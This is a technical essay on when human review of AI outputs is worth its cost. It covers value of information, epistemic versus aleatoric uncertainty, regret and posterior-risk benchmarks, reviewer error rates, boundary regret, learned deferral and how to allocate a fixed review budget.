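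New data change a person's beliefs, and so change *U*. The expected fall in *U* is the value of the data for the decision. As Bickford Smith and colleagues note, this equals the EVSI if the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Particular data can raise *U*. For example, an overseer who gave an output a 2% chance of error may give it 12% after seeing an expert hesitate over it. But *U* cannot rise on average under Bayes' rule, because the EVSI is never negative.

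How much of someone's uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data they will get. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in *U* after receiving unlimited data. To calculate it, a researcher must specify the loss, how the model learns and how people gather the data. For example, a model that receives unlimited photographs taken in daylight may stay uncertain about those taken at night.

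### Two outputs with the same chance of error

Suppose an AI system labels customer messages, and an accepted error carries a loss of 20, as in the base example. It labels one message "late delivery" and another "rude", and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong. A reviewer can check the delivery record to find out whether the parcel was late, but has no such record for whether the other message is rude. 70% of informed people would call it rude and 30% would not, however long they studied it, and the employee who relies on the label could be any of them.

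Accepting either label has an expected loss of 6, and reversing it has an expected loss of 14, so the lowest expected loss is 6 for both. Both labels also have a variance of 0.21 and an entropy of 0.61. Every measure of total uncertainty gives the two labels the same score, because it depends only on the 30% chance of error.

Checking the delivery record reduces the expected loss on that label from 6 to 0, at a review cost of 3. Reviewing the "rude" label also costs 3, but it leaves the chance of error at 30% and the expected loss at 6. The 15% review threshold would send both labels to review, because the base example assumed that reviewers fix every error.

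A check can also resolve part of the uncertainty. For example, an overseer who doesn't know what share of informed people would reject the "rude" label could ask a large panel.

| Label | Expected loss before the check | Expected loss after it | Saving | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Late delivery", which a record can settle | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.21 |
| "Rude", which 30% of people are known to reject | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
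| "Rude", which either 0% or 60% would reject, with equal chances | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| "Rude", which either 20% or 40% would reject, with equal chances | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the panel finds that 60% reject the label, the overseer reverses it and expects to lose 8. If nobody rejects it, the expected loss is 0, so the average is 4. In the last row, the panel would reduce the variance of the overseer's beliefs, but most people accept the label either way, so the decision stays the same and the panel doesn't reduce the expected loss.

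### What a reviewer could resolve

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty that more training data could resolve. A reviewer may be able to resolve a different kind of uncertainty.

| | More training data would help | More training data would not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviewer could settle it** | A published tax rule that is missing from the training data | Whether a parcel was late, if the model cannot see delivery records |
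| **A reviewer could not settle it** | A sign of disease that doctors do not recognise, but a model could learn from patients' later outcomes | Whether a borderline message is rude |

A model without access to delivery records must treat a late parcel as a random event. After millions of messages, the model could estimate very precisely that 30% of such labels are wrong, and its epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. An overseer who sent only outputs with high epistemic uncertainty to review would miss an error that a person could find in a minute. The same overseer might send doctors many scans that they can't read any better than the model can.

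Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also miss errors that every version of a model shares. A common score, mutual information, compares several versions of a model. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, so it is high when the versions disagree. If a refund policy changed yesterday and every version learned the old one, they will agree on the wrong answer and the score will be low.

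Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this score in simple simulations in which the model was guaranteed to learn the truth eventually. When the model had seen little data, the score was often far from the actual long-run fall in entropy. It was a better guide to how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation. That may explain why the score still helps developers choose which examples to label for training.

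### Measures that follow the task's loss

In December 2025, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier argued in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single measure of uncertainty is best for every task. They define epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which a model's expected loss would fall if it learned the true probabilities before predicting. This is the value of perfect information about the probabilities. It can be much lower than the value of knowing the outcome, which may be random even when its probabilities are known.

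Their measure depends on the chosen loss. Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the measure is 0.1 for the label that either nobody or 60% of people would reject. Multiplying this by 20, the cost of an error, gives the panel's saving of 2. For the label that either 20% or 40% would reject, both the measure and the saving are 0. A measure based on squared or log loss would be above 0 for both labels.

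Hofman and colleagues also prove that total uncertainty, calculated with the evaluator's loss, is the best score for selective prediction, in which a system may abstain. They evaluate scores with a measure like the area under the risk-coverage curve. Outputs that the system accepts earlier count toward the average loss at more levels of coverage, so the area is smallest when the system accepts outputs in order of expected loss, lowest first. That expected loss is the total uncertainty. Many researchers use these curves to judge epistemic scores, which Hofman and colleagues consider questionable because the task calls for total uncertainty instead.

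In their experiments, other measures did best on other tasks. To test out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then checked whether epistemic scores could pick out images from three other collections. Mutual information, their measure under log loss, did best in all nine combinations of method and collection. With a group of separately trained networks and one of the collections, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the zero-one measure. The zero-one measure did best in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label for its training. It counts disagreement between versions of a model only when they disagree on the most likely label.

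### The regret task

Ordinary test data cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a single label doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used images that several people had labelled. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Eight more datasets come from the DCIC collection, which includes images of plankton and tree species, and another, APPA-REAL, contains people's guesses at the ages of faces.

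The researchers treat the distribution of people's labels as the true probabilities. A model's regret on an image is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. In one of the two images they give as an example, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the classifier gives each a probability of 50%. Its expected log loss is 0.69, but no prediction could do better, so its regret is 0. In the other, everyone says "cat" but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Its expected loss is 0.60, all of which is regret.

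In selective prediction, the classifier should abstain first on the image that people disagree about, because the expected loss on that image is higher. In the regret task, an evaluator measures how well a score identifies the images with the most regret, so the classifier should abstain first on the image that everyone calls a cat.

Paplhám and colleagues prove that both tasks belong to one family. Suppose a system should answer as many inputs as it can while keeping the average loss and the average regret of its answers under set limits. For each input, let *A* be the loss that even the best prediction would incur and *E* the regret, so that the expected loss is *A* + *E*. The proof attaches a price to each limit, *v* for loss and *w* for regret. Answering an input then costs *v*(*A* + *E*) + *wE*, and the system should answer when this is below the value of one more answer. After rescaling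 the weights so that they add up to 1, the rule is to answer when

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$$

where *τ* is a cut-off. The weight on *E* is never the smaller one, because regret counts toward both limits and *A* counts toward only one. If only the loss has a limit, *λ* is 1/2 and the system ranks inputs by total uncertainty, as Hofman and colleagues found. The best score for ordinary selective prediction therefore gives both kinds of uncertainty equal weight. If only regret has a limit, *λ* is 1 and *A* drops out. For the two images in the example, the order reverses when *λ* is about 0.54.

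The researchers then ranked fourteen or fifteen methods on each task. The table gives the correlation between each ranking and the ranking from the regret task. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Ranking compared with the regret task | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret task, networks retrained | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
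| Detecting somewhat unfamiliar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Detecting very unfamiliar images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs to be reliable.

On MiceBone, a DCIC dataset, some methods ranked first on one task and last on another. DDU scores an image by how unusual its features are compared with those of the training images. It was the best of fifteen methods at detecting images from other datasets but the worst at finding regret, where it did worse than a random order. SNGP, a neural network whose final layer responds to distance from the training data, was the best at finding regret and the worst at active learning.

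Poor estimates are only part of the explanation. Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose which DCIC images to label for training. In 79 of 81 comparisons, choosing images by a standard score from the same network worked better. A model may be badly wrong about an image that resembles few others, so learning its label does little to improve predictions on the rest. The outputs that an overseer most needs to correct may therefore be poor choices for improving the model.

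The regret ranking also depended on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the Evidential method ranked first of fourteen under log loss and thirteenth under the Brier score. This supports Hofman and colleagues' argument that a measure should match the loss. Their finding on active learning looks weaker in the newer data. The zero-one measure did best for seven of the nine methods that had a separate epistemic score for each loss, but its lead in average accuracy never exceeded 0.008, about the usual variation between training runs.

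Selective prediction agreed with the regret task mostly because the images with the highest expected loss also tended to have the most regret. This can change as models improve and more of their remaining loss comes from disagreement between people. On one dataset of tree images, training on everyone's labels instead of one label per image cut the correlation between the expected-loss and regret rankings from 0.98 to 0.25. Current methods help little in such cases. On the two datasets where the distinction mattered most, combining a method's separate estimates of *A* and *E* typically closed only 4% and 9% of the gap between its best single score and the best possible result.

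Disagreement between people is also an imperfect measure of irreducible uncertainty. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may disagree about an animal that would be obvious in the original photograph. A reviewer with the original could resolve uncertainty that the regret task treats as irreducible.

### A benchmark with known posterior risk

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) objects to measuring regret against a single truth, because a model can match that truth by luck. Suppose the training data leave two equally plausible values for a quantity, 10 and 20, and the actual value is 10. A model that predicts 10 has no regret, although nothing in the data favoured 10 over 20.

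Their August 2026 benchmark instead uses posterior risk, which is the model's expected loss averaged over every truth that remains plausible after the training data. The epistemic part is the average amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth. Under squared loss, it is 50 for the lucky model. The spread of the plausible values around their mean of 15 contributes 25, and the distance between 15 and the model's prediction contributes the other 25. For a model that predicts 15, that distance is zero, so the epistemic part is 25.

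The researchers kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated new target numbers from random processes they specified, so that they would know which truths remain plausible. They tested 17 methods under 312 combinations of dataset, process, noise and data coverage, with ten runs of each.

The correlation between a method's epistemic scores and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods, a version of SNGP and VLGP, both use Gaussian processes. These are statistical models that can become less certain farther from their training data. Every method tracked the spread of plausible values better than the full epistemic part, so the scores partly missed errors in the models' own predictions. The scores tracked regret against the truth poorly.

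The rankings were fairly stable. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical, was 0.78 across datasets for epistemic uncertainty and 0.89 for aleatoric uncertainty. Across types of noise, data coverage and generating process, W was at least 0.81 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.93 for aleatoric uncertainty. Methods did somewhat better when their assumptions matched the process that generated the data, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

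These stable rankings are compatible with the reversals that Paplhám and colleagues found, because Wizgall and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied the data, while Paplhám and colleagues compared different tasks on the same data. Where the studies overlap, they largely agree. Most regret rankings were also similar between training runs, and the order in the posterior-risk benchmark did not hold when the task changed. In that test, models trained on white wine had to recognise red wine. Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and when all the red wines were included, the detection ranking closely matched the posterior-risk ranking, with a W of 0.89, where 0.5 means no relation between two rankings. After the researchers matched the red and white wines for distance from the training data, W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64.

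The studies differ on the right target, but the two targets are closely related. An overseer can't see the actual regret on a new output, so the most useful score is the expected regret given the training data. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this score is the best on average for their own task, and Wizgall and colleagues use it as their target. Even a perfect probability of rain correlates imperfectly with whether it rains, and similarly, a weak correlation between the scores and actual regret does not by itself show that the scores are bad.

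Methods that do best on one benchmark do not reliably do well on the other. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on one label per image, Evidential was the best at finding regret on seven of the eight DCIC datasets. A related method for predicting numbers was one of the two worst in the posterior-risk benchmark. The tasks, losses and kinds of data all differed between the benchmarks, and neither study tested language models.

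Both benchmarks also compare a model with the best prediction from the same inputs. Neither would credit a score for identifying the "late delivery" label as worth checking, because the model's inputs don't include the delivery record. To test whether a score identifies outputs worth checking, an evaluator needs to know which outputs were wrong and what reviewers found and changed.

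## When is a human review worth its cost?

Whether an output is worth reviewing depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on what the reviewer can find and change. The base example assumed that reviewers find and fix every error, but real reviewers miss errors and sometimes add new ones. Some published methods also assume perfect review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, makes this assumption and leaves reviewer error to future work.

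### Reviewers who miss errors

Suppose reviewers catch 75% of errors. If an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, reviewing it avoids an expected loss of 0.75 × 20*p*, or 15*p*, and costs 3. The review threshold therefore rises from 15% to 3/15, or 20%. With a catch rate of *k*, the threshold is *c*/(*kh*), where *c* is the cost of a review and *h* is the loss from an accepted error.

Estimator A flags a fifth of outputs, and 40% of those are wrong. With imperfect reviewers, reviewing a flagged output avoids an average loss of 6 instead of 8. The net gain after the cost of review is 3, so A's decision value falls from 1.0 to 0.6 per output. A score that identified every wrong output would be worth only 1.2, compared with 1.7 when reviewers were perfect.

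Less reliable reviewers can also change which estimator is better. Estimator D flags only 5% of outputs, but all of them are wrong.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Review threshold | Value of A | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 33% | 45% | 0 | 0.18 |

An overseer who measured the estimators carefully but assumed perfect reviewers would choose A, even if the actual reviewers caught only half the errors.

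Reviewers may also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct outputs they see, a review removes *kp* errors on average and adds *f*(1 − *p*). It is worth its cost when

$$p > \frac{c/h + f}{k + f}$$

If reviewers catch 75% of errors and make harmful changes to 5% of correct outputs, the threshold rises to 25%. A is then worth 0.48, while D is still worth 0.6 because it never sends a correct output to a reviewer.

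### A fixed error rate after review

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a different rule for systems that read invoices, bank statements and similar documents. Lonkar assumes that every reviewed item has the same remaining chance of error, *r*, however likely it was to be wrong before. Review then has the lower expected loss when

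$$p > r + \frac{c}{h}$$

If 10% of items are still wrong after review, the threshold at the base costs is 25%.

This is the previous formula with *f* equal to *r* and *k* equal to 1 − *r*. It describes a person who is wrong equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, as might happen if the person redid the work without looking at the AI's answer. A person who only checks the AI's answers will usually leave fewer errors when the AI made fewer.

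The two assumptions can lead to different decisions. If an output has a 22% chance of error, a reviewer who catches 75% of errors avoids an expected loss of 3.3, slightly more than the review costs. A reviewer who always leaves a 10% chance of error avoids an expected loss of only 2.4, which is less than the review costs. If the output started with a 5% chance of error, the second reviewer would raise it to 10%.

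Lonkar's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how reviewers perform, but it recommends recording how often they accept the machine's errors and how often they change its correct outputs. With those two rates, an overseer can use the general formula instead of choosing between the assumptions.

Reviewers can also produce a fixed error rate by spending more time on riskier outputs. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who decides in advance how long to check a draft. The longer the check, the smaller the chance that an error remains, so each extra minute is worth less than the one before. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile until the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

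A person who follows this rule checks a draft with a 10% chance of error for about 12 minutes and one with a 20% chance for about 16. Both drafts end up with a 0.85% chance of error. The error rate after review is fixed, as in Lonkar's rule, but the review takes longer when the initial chance of error is higher. A draft whose chance of error is already below 0.85% isn't worth checking.

The model assumes that reviewers know how often drafts are wrong. Lijo tested what happens when they don't, by having an AI check figures in business briefs. When its instructions put the error rate at a tenth of the true rate, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but the result suggests a risk in showing reviewers a score that understates the chance of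 error.

### How many errors reviewers catch

In some settings, reviewers remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, cites a fall of nearly 90% in clinically significant errors, from 63.6% to 7.8%, after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends partly on the kind of error. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but nothing in a draft points to a relevant case that the AI left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines legal uses of AI, argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on clinical notes. Of the methods with few false alarms, the best flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. If human reviewers had that catch rate, the outputs that A flags would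 not quite be worth reviewing in the base example. An overseer therefore has to choose between a cheap review that catches few omissions and an expensive one that catches more.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors in which people searched for targets in images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. The catch rate may therefore depend partly on the estimator. An estimator that sends reviewers a higher share of wrong outputs could help them notice more of the errors, a benefit that the decision value leaves out.

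A failed review can do further harm if no one checks the case again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-assistance programme. In the simulation, AI flags some cases and staff review others in the ordinary way. An ordinary review may still find an error that the AI misses. But a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, so if the reviewer fails to correct an error, it remains and the time spent on the review is wasted.

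Reviewers differ too. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) studied 541,621 reviews in which bookkeepers checked an AI system's entries and confirmed them 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey compared two groups of bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions. Other reviewers left 99.2% of one group's corrections in place, but only 5.2% of the other's.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers split the groups by the share of corrections that survived, with a cutoff at 85%. About 99% of all corrections survived, which suggests that the less reliable group made few of them. But an overseer could not have identified that group from its working habits, because it scored slightly higher than the reliable group on a profile based on speed, consistency and lack of revision.

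### Boundary regret

Catch rates work for reviews that either find an error or do not. But reviewers often give an opinion, which the overseer weighs against the model's estimate before choosing an action. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar measure the value of such an opinion by its "boundary regret", the loss from keeping the model's chosen action after the reviewer's judgment has made another action better.

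Let *d*₀ be the best action given only the model's output, and let *j* be the reviewer's judgment. With *L* as the loss and *θ* as the truth, the boundary regret is

$$B(j) = \mathbb{E}[L(d_0,\theta)\mid j] - \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)\mid j]$$

The value of consulting the reviewer is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), with the judgment as the signal:

$$\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_j\big[\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)\mid j]\big]$$

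Three steps show that this equals the expected boundary regret.

1. Before the consultation, *d*₀ is the best action, so the first term equals the expected loss from *d*₀.
2. The probabilities after the consultation average back to the probabilities before it. The expected loss from *d*₀ is therefore the same if we calculate it separately for each possible judgment and then take the average.
3. Both terms are now averages over the possible judgments, so we can subtract one from the other inside a single average:

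$$\mathbb{E}_j\big[\mathbb{E}[L(d_0,\theta)\mid j] - \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,\theta)\mid j]\big] = \mathbb{E}_j[B(j)]$$

Boundary regret is never negative, and it is 0 whenever *d*₀ is still the best action. The consultation therefore has positive value only if at least one possible judgment would make another action better. Shah and colleagues also verified the proof by computer.

For example, suppose a model gives an output a 10% chance of error. An overseer can accept it, with a loss of 20 if it is wrong, or have someone redo it for 8. Redoing it is better only if the chance of error is above 40%. A reviewer has doubts about a quarter of such outputs, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the rest. Both rates are below 40%, so the overseer should accept the output whether or not the reviewer has doubts, and the review is not worth its cost.

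The reviewer's judgments reduce the expected log loss from 0.325 to 0.262, but they are worth nothing when redoing an output costs 8, because the overseer accepts the output either way. If redoing it costs 4, the overseer should redo any output with more than a 20% chance of error. Accepting a doubtful output has an expected loss of 6, so redoing it saves 2. The reviewer doubts one output in four, so a review saves an average of 0.5 per output and should cost no more than that.

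The review threshold is a special case. In the base example, keeping an output after a reviewer finds an error in it would lose 20. The reviewer catches 75% of errors, so a review finds one with probability 0.75*p*, and the expected boundary regret is 15*p*. Setting this equal to the review cost of 3 gives the 20% threshold again.

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves that information is valuable only if it can change the best action. It also shows that information is worth most to someone undecided between actions, because even a small shift in the probabilities can then settle the choice.

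Shah and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which one action was safe enough to be the best choice whatever a reviewer judged. Consulting the simulated reviewers therefore had no value, even though they reduced log loss by 0.595 on average, more than in another simulation where their judgments did affect decisions.

### The chest X-ray experiment

To test the measure on real judgments, the researchers used 500 chest X-rays, an image classifier and five radiologists. The task was to decide whether each image showed each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each radiologist, the correct answer was the majority vote of the other four.

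A statistical model estimated the probability of disease from both the classifier's output and the radiologist's answer. The researchers then measured each image's boundary regret and how much the radiologist's answer improved the prediction. They repeated this for three cost structures with the same images, classifier and answers.

| Costs | Probability of disease at which the action changes | Correlation between improved prediction and boundary regret | Pairs with any boundary regret |
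|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally costly | 1/2 | 0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Missed disease five times as costly | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| False alarm five times as costly | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

When false alarms and missed cases were weighted equally, radiologists who improved the prediction often changed the decision as well. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily, the best decision was to assume the disease was absent unless its probability was above 83%. The classifier rarely gave a probability near that level. A radiologist who raised the probability from 30% to 70% would add a lot of information without changing the decision. In this setting, an average of 97.4% of the strongest disagreements between radiologist and classifier had no estimated boundary regret.

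The researchers asked whether boundary regret could help an overseer choose which images to review. They predicted each radiologist's likely answers and ranked the images by expected boundary regret. They compared this with ranking by how close the classifier's probability was to the decision boundary, and with ranking by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction. The table gives the average gain from reviewing 10% of images rather than none. With equal costs, a gain of 0.01 means one more correct decision per hundred.

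| Way of choosing images | Equal costs | Costly misses | Costly false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Added expertise | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

When errors were penalized equally, ranking by boundary regret came close to the maximum possible gain of 0.1. Ranking by added expertise was only slightly better than random review, because it often selected images on which the radiologist was informative but the action stayed the same. When false alarms were penalized heavily, the advantage of boundary regret disappeared, because even choosing the images with hindsight gained only 0.007.

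Boundary regret beat distance to the boundary in 24 of the 25 pairs and tied in the other, which had equal costs. The statistical test behind that comparison overstates the certainty because it treats the pairs as independent. The same five radiologists read the same images, and each helped set the correct answers for the others, so one unusual radiologist or set of images could affect many pairs at once.

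A larger version with eight radiologists and six classifiers had 240 pairs, though it used the same images. The three correlations were 0.470, 0.196 and −0.056. For every classifier, the correlation was highest with equal costs, but with costly misses it was now positive. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the link between expertise and decision value can weaken than that it can reverse.

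The advantage of choosing images by boundary regret rather than distance to the boundary also depended heavily on the classifiers. When all errors counted equally, the advantage shrank from 0.014 to 0.002. When misses counted more, it grew from 0.003 to 0.016. Distance to the boundary is simpler to calculate and doesn't require past examples of the reviewer's judgments, so it may be good enough for many overseers.

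### Biased probabilities

Boundary regret is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In a stress test, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the estimated odds by about 2.7, which turns a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%. They then counted false positives, cases where the estimate was above 0 but a consultation had no value. There had been none before the change.

| Simulation | Bias in the model's probability | Bias in the probability after consultation |
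|---|---|---|
| Judgments sometimes change the best action | 49–51% false positives | 0% |
| One safe action is always best | 0% | 23–40% false positives |

In the first simulation, biasing the model's probability often changed the default action in the estimate. The reviewer then appeared valuable for correcting a choice that an unbiased model would not have made. In the second, the safe action remained the default, but biasing the later probability made some judgments appear to call for a different action. Either bias would send reviewers to cases where they could not help.

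As with estimator A-low, biases do harm when they move a probability across a boundary, so an estimator with a low average calibration error can still produce false positives.

The X-ray experiment may itself have overstated the value of the radiologists, because some of the gain may have come from correcting the classifier, which an overseer could do without a radiologist. With equal costs, random review of half the images raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the classifier's own decisions must have been wrong in about 40% of cases or more. The researchers had adjusted its probabilities by temperature scaling, which makes them all more or less extreme but cannot move any of them across 50%. The statistical model that added the radiologist's answer could make larger corrections. This affects the size of the gains more than the comparison between ways of choosing images, since all the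 methods used the same corrected probabilities.

Using the wrong costs can be just as harmful. The researchers ranked images by boundary regret for equal costs, then measured the results with misses five times as costly. At budgets of up to 20% of images, this ranking selected none of the images that the ranking based on the right costs did. Reviewing half of the images in this order gained about 0.21, less than the 0.27 from random review.

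### Deciding when to ask a person

The idea of asking a person only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost is older than boundary regret. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, built systems that decide this for each case, following earlier work by Kamar and co-authors. Their method estimates the probability of each correct answer, the probability of each reply from the person, and how each reply would change the first estimate. It then consults the person if

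$$\text{expected utility after asking} - \text{cost of asking} > \text{expected utility without asking}$$

A human review is worth its cost exactly when the expected boundary regret exceeds that cost. Wilder and colleagues calibrated all three estimates because the expected utilities mean little without calibration.

They also trained the three parts together, so that the model could specialize in the cases it would have to handle alone. When classifying galaxies, this reduced the total loss from errors and queries by 39% on average for the simplest model and 9% for larger ones. When finding breast cancer in tissue images, the average reductions were at most about 5%, and with only 127 images, some of the differences could be due to chance.

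In the cancer task, a tenth of the images accounted for more than two thirds of the pathologists' errors. The jointly trained model made no errors on these images, while a model trained on its own had a 29% error rate. However, the jointly trained model made more errors on images that pathologists almost always read correctly. A jointly trained model may therefore do worse than an ordinary one when it has to work without people.

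Another approach, called learned deferral, trains a system to decide directly who should answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a rule that passes some cases to a person, whose answer is then final. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is again to choose whoever is more likely to be right.

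A system that must use an expert's answers unchanged can waste information. Suppose a forecaster's temperature predictions are always exactly 3 degrees too high. The system may never request them, although subtracting 3 degrees would make them perfect. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) presents a method that learns such corrections while it learns which experts to consult. An expert's early answers can look worthless because the correction is still poor, so the method gives extra chances to experts whose value is uncertain. On four sequences of test data, its total cost was lower than that of seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

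Other researchers have added the option of giving the expert more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of advice for that expert, each with its own fee. With the right advice, an expert who would otherwise be a poor choice may become the best one.

When a reviewer can only recommend one of two actions, the overseer can follow the recommendation, ignore it, or do the opposite if the reviewer is reliably wrong. A deferral rule trained with the right costs can therefore make the same decisions as the value-of-information rule. The two rules differ more when reviewers express degrees of confidence or there are more than two actions.

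The results also depend on how well a deferral rule can learn from limited data. Shah and colleagues included learned deferral in the X-ray experiment, training it on 280 images at a time to predict when a radiologist's answer would lead to a better action. With equal costs and a 10% budget, a version based on logistic regression gained 0.029, less than random review. A version based on a small decision tree gained 0.080, close to the 0.088 for boundary regret. Most of boundary regret's apparent advantage over learned deferral therefore came from a poor choice of classifier. Boundary regret does have a practical advantage when costs change, because an overseer can recalculate the value of each review from the same estimated probabilities, while a learned deferral rule would need retraining.

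## How should limited review time be divided among outputs?

In the comparisons so far, an overseer can buy any number of reviews at a fixed cost each. Many overseers instead have a fixed team and pay it the same wages however many outputs it checks. Reviewing one output then takes time that could have gone to another, so an output's chance of error is no longer enough to decide whether to review it.

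### The price of reviewer time

Let *vᵢ* be the expected loss that reviewing output *i* avoids, and *mᵢ* the minutes the review takes. The overseer ranks outputs by *vᵢ*/*mᵢ* and works down the list until the time runs out. A two-minute review that avoids a loss of 4 comes before a twelve-minute review that avoids a loss of 12, because it avoids a loss of 2 per minute instead of 1.

The last output that reviewers reach sets the price of their time. If its review saves *λ* per minute, one more minute of reviewer time would also save about *λ*, and the overseer should review an output when

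$$v_i > \lambda\, m_i$$

This is the earlier rule with *λmᵢ* in place of the review cost. *λ* depends on the other outputs. It rises on a day with twice as many risky outputs, so some outputs that would have been worth reviewing the day before no longer are.

The ranking can fail when reviews are long and cannot be split. Suppose an hour remains, one review takes 10 minutes and saves 12, and another takes the full hour and saves 60. The short review ranks first but leaves too little time for the long one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* notes that finding the exact solution is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits a limit. The ranking never falls short of that solution by more than the value of the first review that doesn't fit, so the loss is small when there are many short reviews.

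Reviewing the riskiest outputs first makes sense when unreviewed outputs must be accepted. With a classifier, an unreviewed answer can also be reversed. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* shows that if *p* is the probability of one of two labels, and both mistakes are equally bad, a perfect review avoids an expected loss of min(*p*, 1 − *p*). This loss is largest when *p* is 50%, so reviewers should take the cases closest to that value. In the paper's simulations, where most scores were near 0 or 1, extra reviews beyond a certain point brought little benefit.

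### Estimators A and D with a fixed budget

Suppose reviewers can check 10% of the outputs in the base example, and the overseer has already paid for their time. Estimator A flags a fifth of outputs, so reviewers can check only half of the flagged ones. They find four errors per hundred outputs, which saves 0.8 per output. With estimator D, they check the 5% of outputs that are certainly wrong, which saves 1.0, and a random 5% of the rest, which adds about 0.05. D therefore saves more than A, at about 1.05 per output, although A was better when the overseer could buy any number of reviews at 3 each.

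Reviewers would save 0.2 by checking a random 10% of outputs, without using the score. Subtracting this from the saving gives decision values at this budget of 0.6 for A and 0.85 for D.

| Share of outputs reviewed | Saving with random choice | Saving with A | Saving with D | Value of one more review with A | Value of one more review with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 8 | 1.05 |
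| 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 8 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 1.05 |

The order reverses at a budget of about 14%. Below that, D's certainty matters most, because every review of a correct output wastes time. Above it, reviewers have already checked all the errors D identifies, but some of the outputs flagged by A remain unreviewed.

The last two columns show whether the budget is the right size. At a budget of 10%, another review saves 8 with A, so an overseer who can hire extra reviewers at 3 per review should keep hiring until every flagged output has been checked. With D, another review saves only 1.05, so some reviewers may be more useful on other work.

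An overseer can also cover more outputs by spending less time on each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence of the risk from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

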